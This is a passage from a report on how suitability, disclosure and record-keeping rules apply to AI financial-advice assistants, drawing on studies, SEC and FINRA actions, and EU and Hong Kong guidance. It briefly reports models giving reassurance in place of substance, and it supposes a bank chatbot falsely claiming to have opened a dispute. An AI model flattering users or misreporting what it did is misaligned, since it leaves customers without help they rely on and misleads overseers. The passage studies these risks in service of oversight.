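Making an assistant consider the alternatives is harder. The SEC staff's view is that a firm should start with a broad range of investments and narrow it to fit the customer, and that comparing several share classes of one fund is not enough. The saver's best alternative was to repay her card, but an assistant that can see only the bank's fund list will probably not suggest that. The staff's own examples are all investments, so a broker could argue that repaying a card is not an alternative in their sense. That argument would not help much, because the broker must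 base the recommendation on the saver's profile, which includes her debts.

A chatbot with access to more information does not necessarily give more personal advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a fixed menu of 20 products, with and without web search. With search, all four spread the money more widely, but three also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

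### A reasonable basis for the recommendation

An adviser who has collected the right facts must also use them. Ross and Lo built statistical models that predicted each recommended portfolio from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed. The client's stated risk tolerance usually accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable AI model they tested, used the details more evenly.

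No regulator requires advisers to give every fact about a client equal weight, and a client who cannot bear losses may well need a portfolio built around that fact. Ross and Lo therefore go too far when they regard advice that rests on one dominant fact as unsuitable by the legal standard. Their method does, however, reveal advice that only looks personal. If changing a client's income from $30,000 to $150,000 hardly alters the portfolio, a firm should at least be able to explain why.

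Relying on a single answer is riskier when people do not answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey that asked the same households the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different one of the four possible answers. The researchers described 800 of the households to seven recent models, changing only that answer. The recommended share of stocks changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points where the answer had changed. Sending the same prompt twice changed it by at most 4.2 points, so randomness in the models' output explains little of the difference.

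Advice should move somewhat when a client's answer changes, and Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much. They treated each answer as a mixture of the person's real attitude and noise. An adviser who knows the client's age, wealth and other facts can predict the answer, then move only part of the way from that prediction towards what the client actually said. The part is

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

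where ρ is the correlation between the same person's two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict. A client who moves up one level should therefore shift the adviser's estimate by about a third of a level. By this yardstick the models' advice swung 2.4 to 3.3 times too much.

The yardstick rests on debatable assumptions. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people's attitudes may really have changed. The excess also shrinks if people's answers are more reliable than assumed. With reliability (ρ) set at 0.8, advice from six of the seven models still swung 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should have, and the seventh model's swing was about right. The size of the swing does not depend on these assumptions, and it was about as large in a separate six-month retest with no crisis in between. Advice to clients under 40 was the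 least stable.

Adding a warning that answers to the risk question are unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also raised the recommended stock holding for clients who had refused all risk from 4% to 22%. That advice is unsuitable for a client who meant her answer. Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, the adviser queried an answer that differed from the client's previous one, and the client either corrected it or confirmed the change. The unwanted swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still followed changes that the client confirmed. Real clients will be less clear than a script, but a good human adviser would ask the same question. The original audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees to the model providers, so a firm could easily run a similar audit on its own assistant.

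Models can also have the decisive fact and fail to use it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 models on 230 requests for advice in nine fields. In one request, a user who owes $12,000 on a credit card at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrency to buy. Human raters judged whether each answer would still give useful help without its purely supportive sentences. When a request had a hidden obstacle like this debt, the share of answers that gave reassurance in place of substance ranged from 0% to 37.7% across models, and more capable models generally did better. These figures cover all nine fields together, so they do not give a failure rate for financial advice.

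*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's recommendations every year. Following the advice would move most respondents closer to what standard economic theory recommends. Nearly all the simulated savers had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, and they held mostly diversified funds, with a falling share of stocks after 45. The model did less well when circumstances changed. After a job loss, it told people to cut their spending sharply even when they had savings. It also recommended more stocks to men than to women, and about a third of that gap remained when the researchers changed only the gender label on a request.

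These results are compatible with Ross and Lo's, because advice can be sound on average but fit individuals poorly. Good average advice is a strong argument for letting people use these tools, but a broker owes the suitability duty to each customer separately. The simulation also leaves out debt management and insurance, so it does not cover the saver's problem. There seem to be few tests of insurance advice against any suitability standard.

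### Conflicts of interest

The bank has a financial incentive not to mention the woman's debt. If she invests, it keeps collecting $1,760 a year in interest and may also earn a fee on the fund. Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to disclose or eliminate its conflicts of interest. The broker must also curb incentives that might sway individual employees, for instance by banning bonuses for selling a particular fund within a set period.

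An assistant earns no bonus, which removes one long-standing source of bias. But a firm could create the same bias by instructing the model to mention its own funds first, or by training it on replies that led to sales. The rule's special treatment of employee incentives covers only natural persons, so it does not apply to such an instruction, but the broader duty not to put the firm's interest first does. The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive technology would have addressed these conflicts more directly.

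A firm could check for bias by running the same imaginary customers through the assistant twice, swapping the fees on two similar funds between runs. If the assistant switches its recommendation to whichever fund earns the firm more, it is biased, whether or not anyone intended it. Customer satisfaction would not reveal this bias. Takayanagi and colleagues also compared an extroverted assistant with a conscientious one. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted one again, although they ranked the shares less accurately after talking to it. The groups were small, but a firm that keeps whichever version its customers prefer could end up with the one that gives worse advice.

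### From questionnaires to conversation

Regulators faced a simpler version of these problems with robo-advisers, online services that use an algorithm to choose a portfolio from a client's questionnaire answers. The SEC (2017) published staff guidance on their disclosure, suitability and compliance duties. The staff treated robo-advisers as fiduciaries, like other advisers. They wrote no new rules, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017). They asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires gathered enough information, whether the questions were clear, and how they handled contradictory answers. If a client chose a portfolio other than the recommended one, the firm could explain why its recommendation might suit the client better.

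The best-known cases the SEC later brought against robo-advisers concerned what firms told clients. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges that they had not told clients how the cash held in their robo-adviser portfolios would reduce returns. Schwab's affiliated bank earned money by lending that cash out. The SEC treated the case as misleading disclosure, though the underlying problem was a conflict of interest built into the portfolios.

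A questionnaire is much easier to inspect than a conversation. A form with ten questions and five possible answers to each can be completed in 9,765,625 ways, and a program can check the recommendation for every one. If the form leaves out debt, it does so for every customer, and an examiner can see the gap by reading one page. An LLM assistant might ask only 95 out of 100 customers about debt, so an examiner would have to read many conversations to find the fault.

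Free text also has advantages. The saver might mention her card debt without being asked, which a form with no box for debt would miss, and an assistant can ask about a contradiction at once. But the advice then depends on how people write. About two-thirds of the gender gap that Choukhmane and colleagues found came from men and women writing different requests. Some of that may reflect real differences in what they wanted, and some only differences in phrasing, which a fixed form would have filtered out.

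### Hong Kong and the European Union

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has addressed language models more specifically than the SEC has. It issued a circular on 12 November 2024, effective immediately, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). The SFC supports responsible use of the models, which firms there already used to answer clients' questions. But the circular treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses, according to the law firm Linklaters. Extra precautions for these uses include validating the model, reviewing it continually and keeping a human in the loop, DigiconAsia reports. The circular also calls for testing how much rewording a prompt changes the output, similar to what Bakshi and colleagues did. Firms planning a high-risk use should consider whether they must notify the SFC,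 according to A&O Shearman.

The human in the loop is meant to check an answer for factual errors before the client sees it. The reviewer would find no such errors in the answer given to the saver, and would catch what the assistant failed to ask only if the firm had also told its staff to look for it. In June 2026, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *SFC circular to licensed corporations on use of generative AI models* still listed the circular as adopted and showed no later change.

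The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a more general statement on 30 May 2024, which it described as initial guidance for firms that use AI in services for retail clients (ESMA, 2024). The statement applies MiFID II's existing duties without adding to them. According to CMS's *ESMA issues first formal guidance on use of AI*, it calls for a "heightened level of diligence" when firms use AI for investment advice, particularly on suitability. Firms should check the information before it goes into the system and the results afterwards. Checking the information beforehand would help the saver if the bank also checked for what the assistant had not collected. The statement appears unchanged, since Digital Policy Alert's *ESMA public statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* listed no later event in June 2026.

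### No penalty for unsuitable LLM advice so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised a firm because a language model gave a customer unsuitable advice. The SEC's first AI cases and Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie" centre on false claims rather than unsuitable advice.

This is weak evidence that the advice has been good. Most people consult general-purpose assistants, which regulators have so far not held to a suitability duty. Many licensed firms seem to limit their own assistants to information and customer service. The woman with the index fund may also never work out what the advice cost her. If a regulator took up her case, it could rely on the missing question and the card balance in the bank's own records, and would not need to find a false statement in the conversation.

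## What the user must be told: disclosure duties

Regulators have penalised firms for what they told customers, or failed to tell them, about AI and automated advice, partly because a false statement on a website is easy to prove. Disclosure covers at least four different facts, and a firm can disclose one carefully and omit the others. The table applies each to the woman who asked her bank's assistant where to invest $20,000 while she owed $8,000 on the bank's credit card.

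| The fact | A rule that deals with it | What the bank's customer would learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adviser is a machine | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | No person wrote the reply |
| What the service cannot do | Regulation Best Interest, for US brokers | The assistant recommends only the bank's funds and does not look at debt |
| Who profits from the recommendation | The fiduciary duty of US investment advisers | The bank earns a fee if she buys the fund |
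| How good the system is | The SEC's Marketing Rule, for investment advisers | Whether the bank can support a claim such as "expert AI advice" |

Unlike with the other facts, the law generally does not require a firm to publish how often its assistant is wrong, but it does punish a firm that makes false claims about the assistant's accuracy.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of any system designed to interact directly with people to make clear to them that they are dealing with AI, whatever the system's risk category (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). In July, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It deferred only certain parts of Article 50 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). The main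 deferral gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content (EY, *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*).

By the first interaction, the provider must tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless a reasonably observant person would find this obvious. It is obvious to someone who opens ChatGPT, but it may not be to a bank customer if the assistant has a human name and shares a chat window with the bank's staff. A bank that puts its own name on the assistant may well count as the provider, even if another company built the model.

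California's narrower rule for health care, Assembly Bill 3030, has applied since January 2025 to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Letters and emails must carry the notice at the top, and online chats must show it throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. The law does not say how careful that review must be, so a doctor who approves forty messages in ten minutes could send them all without the notice. It also does not cover general-purpose assistants that patients use on their own.

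A patient who knows that AI wrote a message still doesn't know whether the message is right. AB 3030's instructions for reaching a human are probably more useful than its AI notice, because a patient who doubts an answer about her test results can use them to check it with a person.

### Stating what the service cannot do

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must tell the customer in writing about any material limits on what it may recommend, before or when it makes the recommendation. If a bank's assistant can suggest only the bank's own funds, the bank's brokerage arm must disclose that.

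The SEC staff's 2017 guidance on robo-advisers addressed almost exactly the saver's problem. It warned firms not to imply that they were providing a comprehensive financial plan if their software ignored a client's tax situation or debts. A firm could apply the same advice to a language model by showing one sentence before any recommendation. The saver might have been $1,280 better off if she had first read, "I have not considered your debts, and paying off a card often beats investing."

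Disclosure works for limits that a firm has chosen. Other limits are harder to state, because nobody can list in advance every question that a language model will answer badly. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies to every reply, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A firm could do better by testing the assistant and telling users which topics it most often gets wrong, though the firm would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

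### Disclosing who pays for the recommendation

The SEC's March 2026 order *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* shows how much a robo-adviser must disclose about its own motives. Ally Invest offered portfolios with no advisory fee and kept 30% of each one in cash. From 2019 to 2022 it recommended this account by default to new robo-adviser clients, and it marketed the account partly to novices.

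Ally earned money from its clients' cash in two ways. An outside clearing broker held the cash and deposited it at several banks, including Ally's own, which earned interest by lending it out. The broker also received interest on the deposits and passed part of it to Ally's brokerage arm as a rebate. Ally's companies therefore earned more when clients held more cash. Ally told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk, but did not tell them until August 2025 that it had chosen the 30% cash allocation partly to replace the fee it had given up.

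Ally also said it managed the portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method of balancing risk against return, but it used the method for only the other 70%. Without admitting or denying the findings, the company agreed to pay $500,000 and send the order to the affected clients. The SEC did not need to show intent, because negligence is enough under the section of the Advisers Act it relied on.

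Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* points out that the Ally order contains no finding that clients lost money. The Schwab case of 2022 was worse in that respect. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less for the same risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022). Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* notes more broadly that SEC staff may assert a conflict during an examination or inquiry without showing that it is material, meaning important enough to matter to a client. Clients may not care about a small conflict, but most would probably want to know that their adviser set a third of their portfolio partly by its own revenue needs.

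Suppose an assistant that counts as an investment adviser recommends one of two similar funds, and the fund's manager pays the assistant's maker $50 for each new investor. Under the reasoning in Ally, the maker would have to disclose the payment and say that it influenced the choice, even if the fund was sensible and the maker had other reasons for picking it. Saying that the maker "may" receive compensation would not be enough, because the SEC said in 2019 that "may" is inadequate when the conflict already exists.

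A company that uses a language model may not know it has anything to disclose. Someone at Ally chose 30% and knew why, but a company that trained its model on replies that led to sign-ups might honestly believe its assistant was neutral until a fee-swapping test revealed the bias.

The Advisers Act does not help someone who asks an assistant to recommend a credit card or loan, since neither is normally a security. The closest rule was the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024), under which the operator of a comparison tool could break the ban on abusive practices by favouring products that earned it more. The circular rested on the part of the ban that protects a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Guidance on Digital Comparison-Shopping Tools, Round Two* explains. People who ask an assistant to choose for them plainly rely on it.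 But the CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01*. The statutory ban remains, so a state attorney general could still make the same argument without the CFPB's support.

The rule for mortgages is stricter. A 1974 federal law forbids paying for referrals to mortgage lenders and related services, and a CFPB opinion of February 2023 applied it to comparison websites that steer users towards companies that pay them. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* listed that opinion as still in effect in April 2026. An assistant that took money to steer borrowers to one lender could break the law even if it told them about the payment.

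### False claims about how good the AI is

The SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims by investment advisers on 18 March 2024, against Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia, a Toronto firm, said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would do well. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Targets AI Washing by Companies, Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* reports that Delphia collected data on members' spending and social media but never used it in its investment algorithms. SEC examiners raised the problem in 2021, but Delphia did not adequately correct its statements until 2023, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations*. Delphia paid a $225,000 fine.

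The SEC (2024) found that Global Predictions, of San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely advertised AI-driven forecasts. The firm paid $175,000. PLANADVISER reports that it also claimed to have a chatbot that generated AI-driven recommendations on how to divide a portfolio. Other violations had little to do with AI, such as advertising a tax service that the firm did not offer and saying it had beaten the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34% without identifying the forecast. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. PLANADVISER notes that the same false claims would have been unlawful about any other technology.

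These cases concerned only whether the AI existed and did what the firm said, not whether it gave good advice. A firm with a real but terrible model could have lawfully made most of the same statements. The later cases in KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026) follow this pattern. In April 2025, for example, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that purchases were automated when contract workers were completing them by hand.

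In June 2026 a Colorado court entered a default judgment ordering AI Financial Education Foundation to pay $1,182,254, more than Delphia and Global Predictions paid together. Despite the defendant's name, nothing in the SEC's account concerns a claim about AI. According to the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026), the case concerned what the purported adviser had told the SEC about itself on an official form, including that it had an office in the Denver area and managed $10 million. The business that occupied the office had never heard of it.

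Texas came closer to addressing quality in its September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and relied on the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, according to Healthcare Dive. It paid no penalty.

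Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe error, and a doctor reviewed the flagged ones. The doctor would not have seen any errors that the second AI missed, so the measured rate could be lower than the true one.

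For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to define any accuracy figure it advertises and explain how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must also disclose known limitations and likely misuses of its products. These terms bind only Pieces, but they would suit any bank or insurer that advertises its assistant's accuracy. Customers can learn little from a claim such as "95% accurate on pensions" unless the firm says who wrote the questions and who marked the answers.

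### Wrong answers from bank chatbots

Most people use a bank's chatbot to ask about a fee or a missing payment, not an investment. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in June 2023, found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots and that about 98 million people had used one in 2022. Customers complained of wrong answers and of "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeats itself and offers no way to reach a person. One customer trying to pay a credit card bill on its due date expected a late fee because the chatbot kept sending them in circles.

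The report's most serious legal point concerns disputes. Federal law generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate after a customer reports an unauthorised debit. A chatbot that recognises only set phrases might respond to "I never bought this" by repeating the transaction details, and the bank might never investigate. A modern language model would probably recognise the complaint, but it could tell the customer that it had opened a dispute when it had not. That is arguably worse, because the customer would stop asking. The complaints in the report date mostly from before banks adopted language models, so they are better evidence about the older, scripted systems than about language models.

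The CFPB warned in its chatbot report that banks can be liable under existing law when their chatbots fail, but it noted in an endnote that the report imposed no obligations and did not interpret any law. That may be why the report is absent from Morgan Lewis's list of withdrawn CFPB guidance. In May 2026 the bureau removed its old press releases and blog from its website. Four senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that it also removed original research and major reports. Americans for Financial Reform found in *Trump CFPB deleted nearly 4,000 webpages spanning 15 years* (2026) that reports generally stayed up but their plain summaries disappeared. Either way, the chatbot report describes the priorities of an earlier leadership, and banks have little reason to expect the current leadership to act on it.

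The CFPB's handling of Bilt, whose credit card can be used to pay rent, supports that reading. After Bilt changed banking partners in February 2026, a consumer group complained to the CFPB about lost rent payments and poor service from AI chatbots, Banking Dive reported. In June, the CFPB announced that Bilt would refund fees to more than 500 newly identified customers. The bureau took no enforcement action, and its statement did not mention chatbots.

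In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on how banks should manage model risk, and explicitly left out generative and agentic AI (Gibson Dunn, *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)*, 2026). Goodwin expects the agencies to address AI soon (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). Examiners have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and identity checks (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). No US bank regulator appears to have penalised a bank for a chatbot's wrong answer. In the UK, the Consumer Duty requires firms to support customers without unreasonable barriers, so a chatbot that traps customers in a loop of unhelpful replies could breach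 it.

### Whether a disclaimer cures bad advice

Companies often respond to all these problems with a notice saying that the chatbot may be wrong and does not give advice. One reasonable argument for this is that adults can decide how much to trust a source once they know what it is, and that a person who ignores a clear warning is partly responsible for the result. Companies might also withdraw useful services if warnings had no legal effect, which is a concern with licensing too.

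Courts give notices some weight. A true notice can define what a company has offered, and Character.AI's defence in Pennsylvania depends on its notices that the characters are fictional. Global Predictions now says that the public parts of its platform are for "educational purposes only" and that anything there that looks like advice is impersonal. That is plausible for a page that every visitor sees, but the same words would be false if attached to a reply about one user's salary and pension.

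American investment advisers also cannot escape their duties by contract, because the Advisers Act voids any term that waives compliance with it. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Prunes Use of Hedge Clauses* reports that Global Predictions' contract tried to protect the firm from "any claim or demand" whatever the legal theory, and to make clients cover claims by third parties. The SEC treated that clause as a violation in its own right. Carlton Fields' *Investment Adviser Hedge Clauses* quotes the SEC's 2019 view that there are "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser may use such a clause with retail clients to disclaim liability that those clients cannot waive. The SEC is concerned that a client who reads the clause may believe it and not sue.

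Adding careful wording to a disclaimer may not help. In January 2026 the SEC faulted a clause in some advisers' retail contracts. The contracts excluded liability for ordinary negligence, although they also said that clients kept their rights under securities law (McDermott, *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement*). According to Alston & Bird (2026), the SEC's position is that clauses of this kind are likely to mislead clients about their legal rights. A misleading disclaimer can therefore leave an adviser in a worse position than having no disclaimer.

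Other fields have similar limits. The FCA bars investment firms from excluding the duties they owe clients under its rules. British consumer law prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, which would matter if a health assistant gave dangerous advice. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a liability release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission.

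General-purpose assistants have the most room to rely on disclaimers, because their makers say they owe none of these professional duties. But a correct statement elsewhere does not necessarily excuse a wrong one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was on its website, but a Canadian tribunal ruled for the customer because he had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

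### Whether people read notices and act on them

Companies often put these warnings in their terms, which few people read. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did spent too little time to have read much of it.

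Telling customers at the start of a conversation that they are talking to a chatbot can greatly reduce sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of an Asian financial company, who received sales calls about renewing a loan. When the company did not reveal that the caller was a chatbot, the chatbot sold as well as experienced staff. Revealing this before the conversation cut purchases by nearly 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot knew less, although it was the same bot. The notice did not help them tell a good loan from a bad one. Attitudes to chatbots may have softened a good deal since then.

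Labels on written arguments seem to matter much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Nearly everyone believed the label, but the messages labelled as AI-written were about as persuasive as the others.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough, and ended up worse off than those who were not told about the conflict. Disclosure might have the same effect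 on the people who decide how hard a chatbot should sell, though not on the language model itself.

Some of these notices are also disappearing from chatbots' answers. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025.

None of these experiments tested a warning attached to a chatbot's personal recommendation about money or symptoms. A bank could do this cheaply by showing half its customers a general warning that AI makes mistakes and the other half a specific warning that the assistant has not considered their debts. It could then count how many customers with credit card debt in each group buy the recommended fund.

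## What must be kept: records of AI conversations

Suppose the woman who put her savings into an index fund works out four years later how much the advice cost her and complains to the bank's brokerage arm. She remembers that the assistant never asked about her credit card, but she has no copy of the chat. The firm may have lawfully deleted it, because SEC rules require brokers to keep customer communications for only three years. FINRA's arbitrators, however, accept claims for up to six years after the event.

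She may still have some evidence, because a broker must keep for six years the facts it collected from a retail customer to make a recommendation. If that record shows her age, time horizon and risk tolerance but nothing about debt, it supports her version of events almost as well as the chat would.

### What the records are for

The retention rules exist so that regulators' staff can "conduct effective examinations", as FINRA puts it. To review past conversations, examiners have to rely on what the firm stored. Customers can also use these records to prove a complaint, as the saver is trying to do.

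Records also deter misconduct. A broker who knows that the firm stores every message is less likely to promise a guaranteed return. A language model has no career at risk, so records can deter only the people who write its instructions and choose its training data. Record-keeping rules cover those people's decisions less clearly than they cover the chats.

### How long firms must keep records

| Who | What they must keep | For how long |
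| --- | --- | --- |
| US brokers (SEC Rule 17a-4) | Communications about the firm's business | 3 years |
| US brokers (SEC Rule 17a-4) | Account information, and facts collected for Regulation Best Interest | 6 years |
| US brokers (FINRA Rule 4511) | Records that FINRA requires and no other rule gives a period for | 6 years |
| US investment advisers (SEC Rule 204-2) | Written communications about recommendations, advice and orders | 5 years from the end of the financial year |
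| UK and EU investment firms | Calls and electronic messages about client orders | 5 years, or 7 if the regulator asks |
| UK and EU investment firms | Suitability reports | Generally 5 years; indefinitely for UK pension transfers |
| US hospitals that treat Medicare patients | Medical records | 5 years, and longer in many states |
| Makers of medical devices sold in the US | Complaint files | The device's expected life, and at least 2 years from its release |
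| US insurers | Files that state examiners use to check sales and claims | Varies by state |

The broker rule, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, covers messages the firm sends and receives, including internal memos. FINRA's *Books and Records* lists chat messages among these records. The firm must store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which it can re-create the original. It therefore cannot change a chatbot's wrong answer in its records without leaving a trace. FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* applies the same storage standard to the records FINRA requires.

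In the UK and the EU, an investment firm that makes a personal recommendation must also give a retail client a suitability report, normally before the deal, explaining why the recommendation suits that client's objectives, finances and capacity for loss. American brokers have no such general duty, since Regulation Best Interest does not require them to write down their reasons for each recommendation. Under the NAIC annuity rule, an American agent must document the basis for recommending an annuity, but a broker may not have to do the same for an index fund.

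A doctor's record of a consultation is usually a note, not a transcript. If a clinic's chatbot asks a patient about her symptoms, the clinic has to record whatever matters to her care, but whether it must also keep every message is much less settled. Medical device law is clearer about complaints. Since February 2026 the FDA's rules have followed an international standard under which a complaint can be any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device is unsafe or performs badly. A patient who types "you gave me the wrong dose" to a chatbot that is a medical device has probably complained to its maker, so the maker needs some way to detect such messages.

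State insurance examiners check how insurers sell policies and handle claims. The NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices requires insurers to keep a complete record of complaints since their last examination. It defines a complaint as any written communication that mainly expresses a grievance, which can include a chat message. An insurer's files are harder to rely on when customers use its app inside ChatGPT. For the driver who wrote that she works from home but visits clients most Fridays, the insurer may have only the entry "no business use", while the message that would show the mistake is in her ChatGPT history.

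### How FINRA classifies a chatbot's messages

FINRA sorts a broker's written communications by audience, and the category determines who has to check them and when. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days, a retail communication goes to more than 25, and an institutional communication goes only to institutional investors such as pension funds. FINRA said in May 2024 that a chatbot's messages could fall into any of the three, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

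Firms must have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, but need not check each message before it is sent. A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam, must generally approve a retail communication in advance if it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm. The firm must also record who approved it. If nobody did, the firm must normally record who prepared or distributed it, which is hard to determine when a chatbot wrote the message.

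Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* suggests that one investor's exchange with a chatbot is likely to be correspondence, while a standard reply sent to more than 25 investors a month is likely to be a retail communication. This distinction works for an older chatbot with 200 scripted answers, because a principal can approve all 200. If 26 customers ask a language model whether a fund is risky, they get 26 differently worded replies. Those could be 26 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication in 26 versions, and when the firm answers the first customer, it cannot know how many others will ask.

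FINRA acknowledges this difficulty, and in July 2026 it proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications need approval in advance. The factors include whether a message contains a recommendation and whether it seems tailored to an individual. The content standards would stay the same, and the comment period closed on 11 September. The proposal is sensible, since a firm can't approve a chatbot's reply before the model has generated it. But if firms check fewer messages in advance, reviewing them afterwards becomes more important, and that requires a record.

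### Which AI records are compulsory

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, lists effective practices in its section on *Communications with the Public*. They include supervision of investor chatbots and "retention of those chat sessions" in line with existing rules. The list is advisory, but firms must still keep the chats, because a chat with a customer about the firm's business is a communication under Rule 17a-4.

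The part on generative AI goes further, but only makes suggestions. FINRA writes that firms "may want to consider" monitoring their systems, which may include "storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting" and "tracking which model version was used and when". Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this is much more specific than the previous year's text. A firm that ignores these suggestions breaks no rule. But if its assistant made a serious mistake, an examiner could ask why the firm's supervisory system, which must be reasonably designed, lacked a precaution that FINRA had described.

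The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

### What it takes to reconstruct an answer

A complete transcript shows what the assistant told the saver, but not why it never asked about debt. The bank may have instructed it to keep interviews short, or a model update the previous week may have changed its behavior. The assistant may also ask most customers about debt but not all, and have missed this one by chance. The transcript would look the same in all three cases, though each calls for a different remedy.

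To tell them apart, the firm would need most of the items in this table. The last column gives the position of an American broker.

| Item | Why it matters | Must the broker keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's messages and the replies | They show what each side wrote | Yes |
| System prompt (the firm's standing instructions to the model) | It may have ruled out a question or favoured a product | Unclear |
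| Model version | The same prompt can get a different answer after an update | No express rule; FINRA suggests it |
| Retrieved documents | The model may have read last year's fund charges | Often the documents, but not which passages the model received |
| Customer data at that moment | A balance may have changed since | Account information, including replaced versions; not necessarily data from the bank |
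| Settings, such as how much randomness the software allows | They affect how much answers vary | No express rule |
| Tool calls (requests the model sends to other software) | A price lookup or calculation may have failed | No express rule, though any resulting order leaves its own record |

It is unclear whether firms must keep a chatbot's system prompt. Rule 17a-4 defines communications to include "sales scripts". If the prompt instructs the model to mention the firm's own funds first and to answer objections to fees in a particular way, a regulator could reasonably call it a script, even though no customer sees it. A prompt that only sets the tone and length of replies is harder to fit into the definition.

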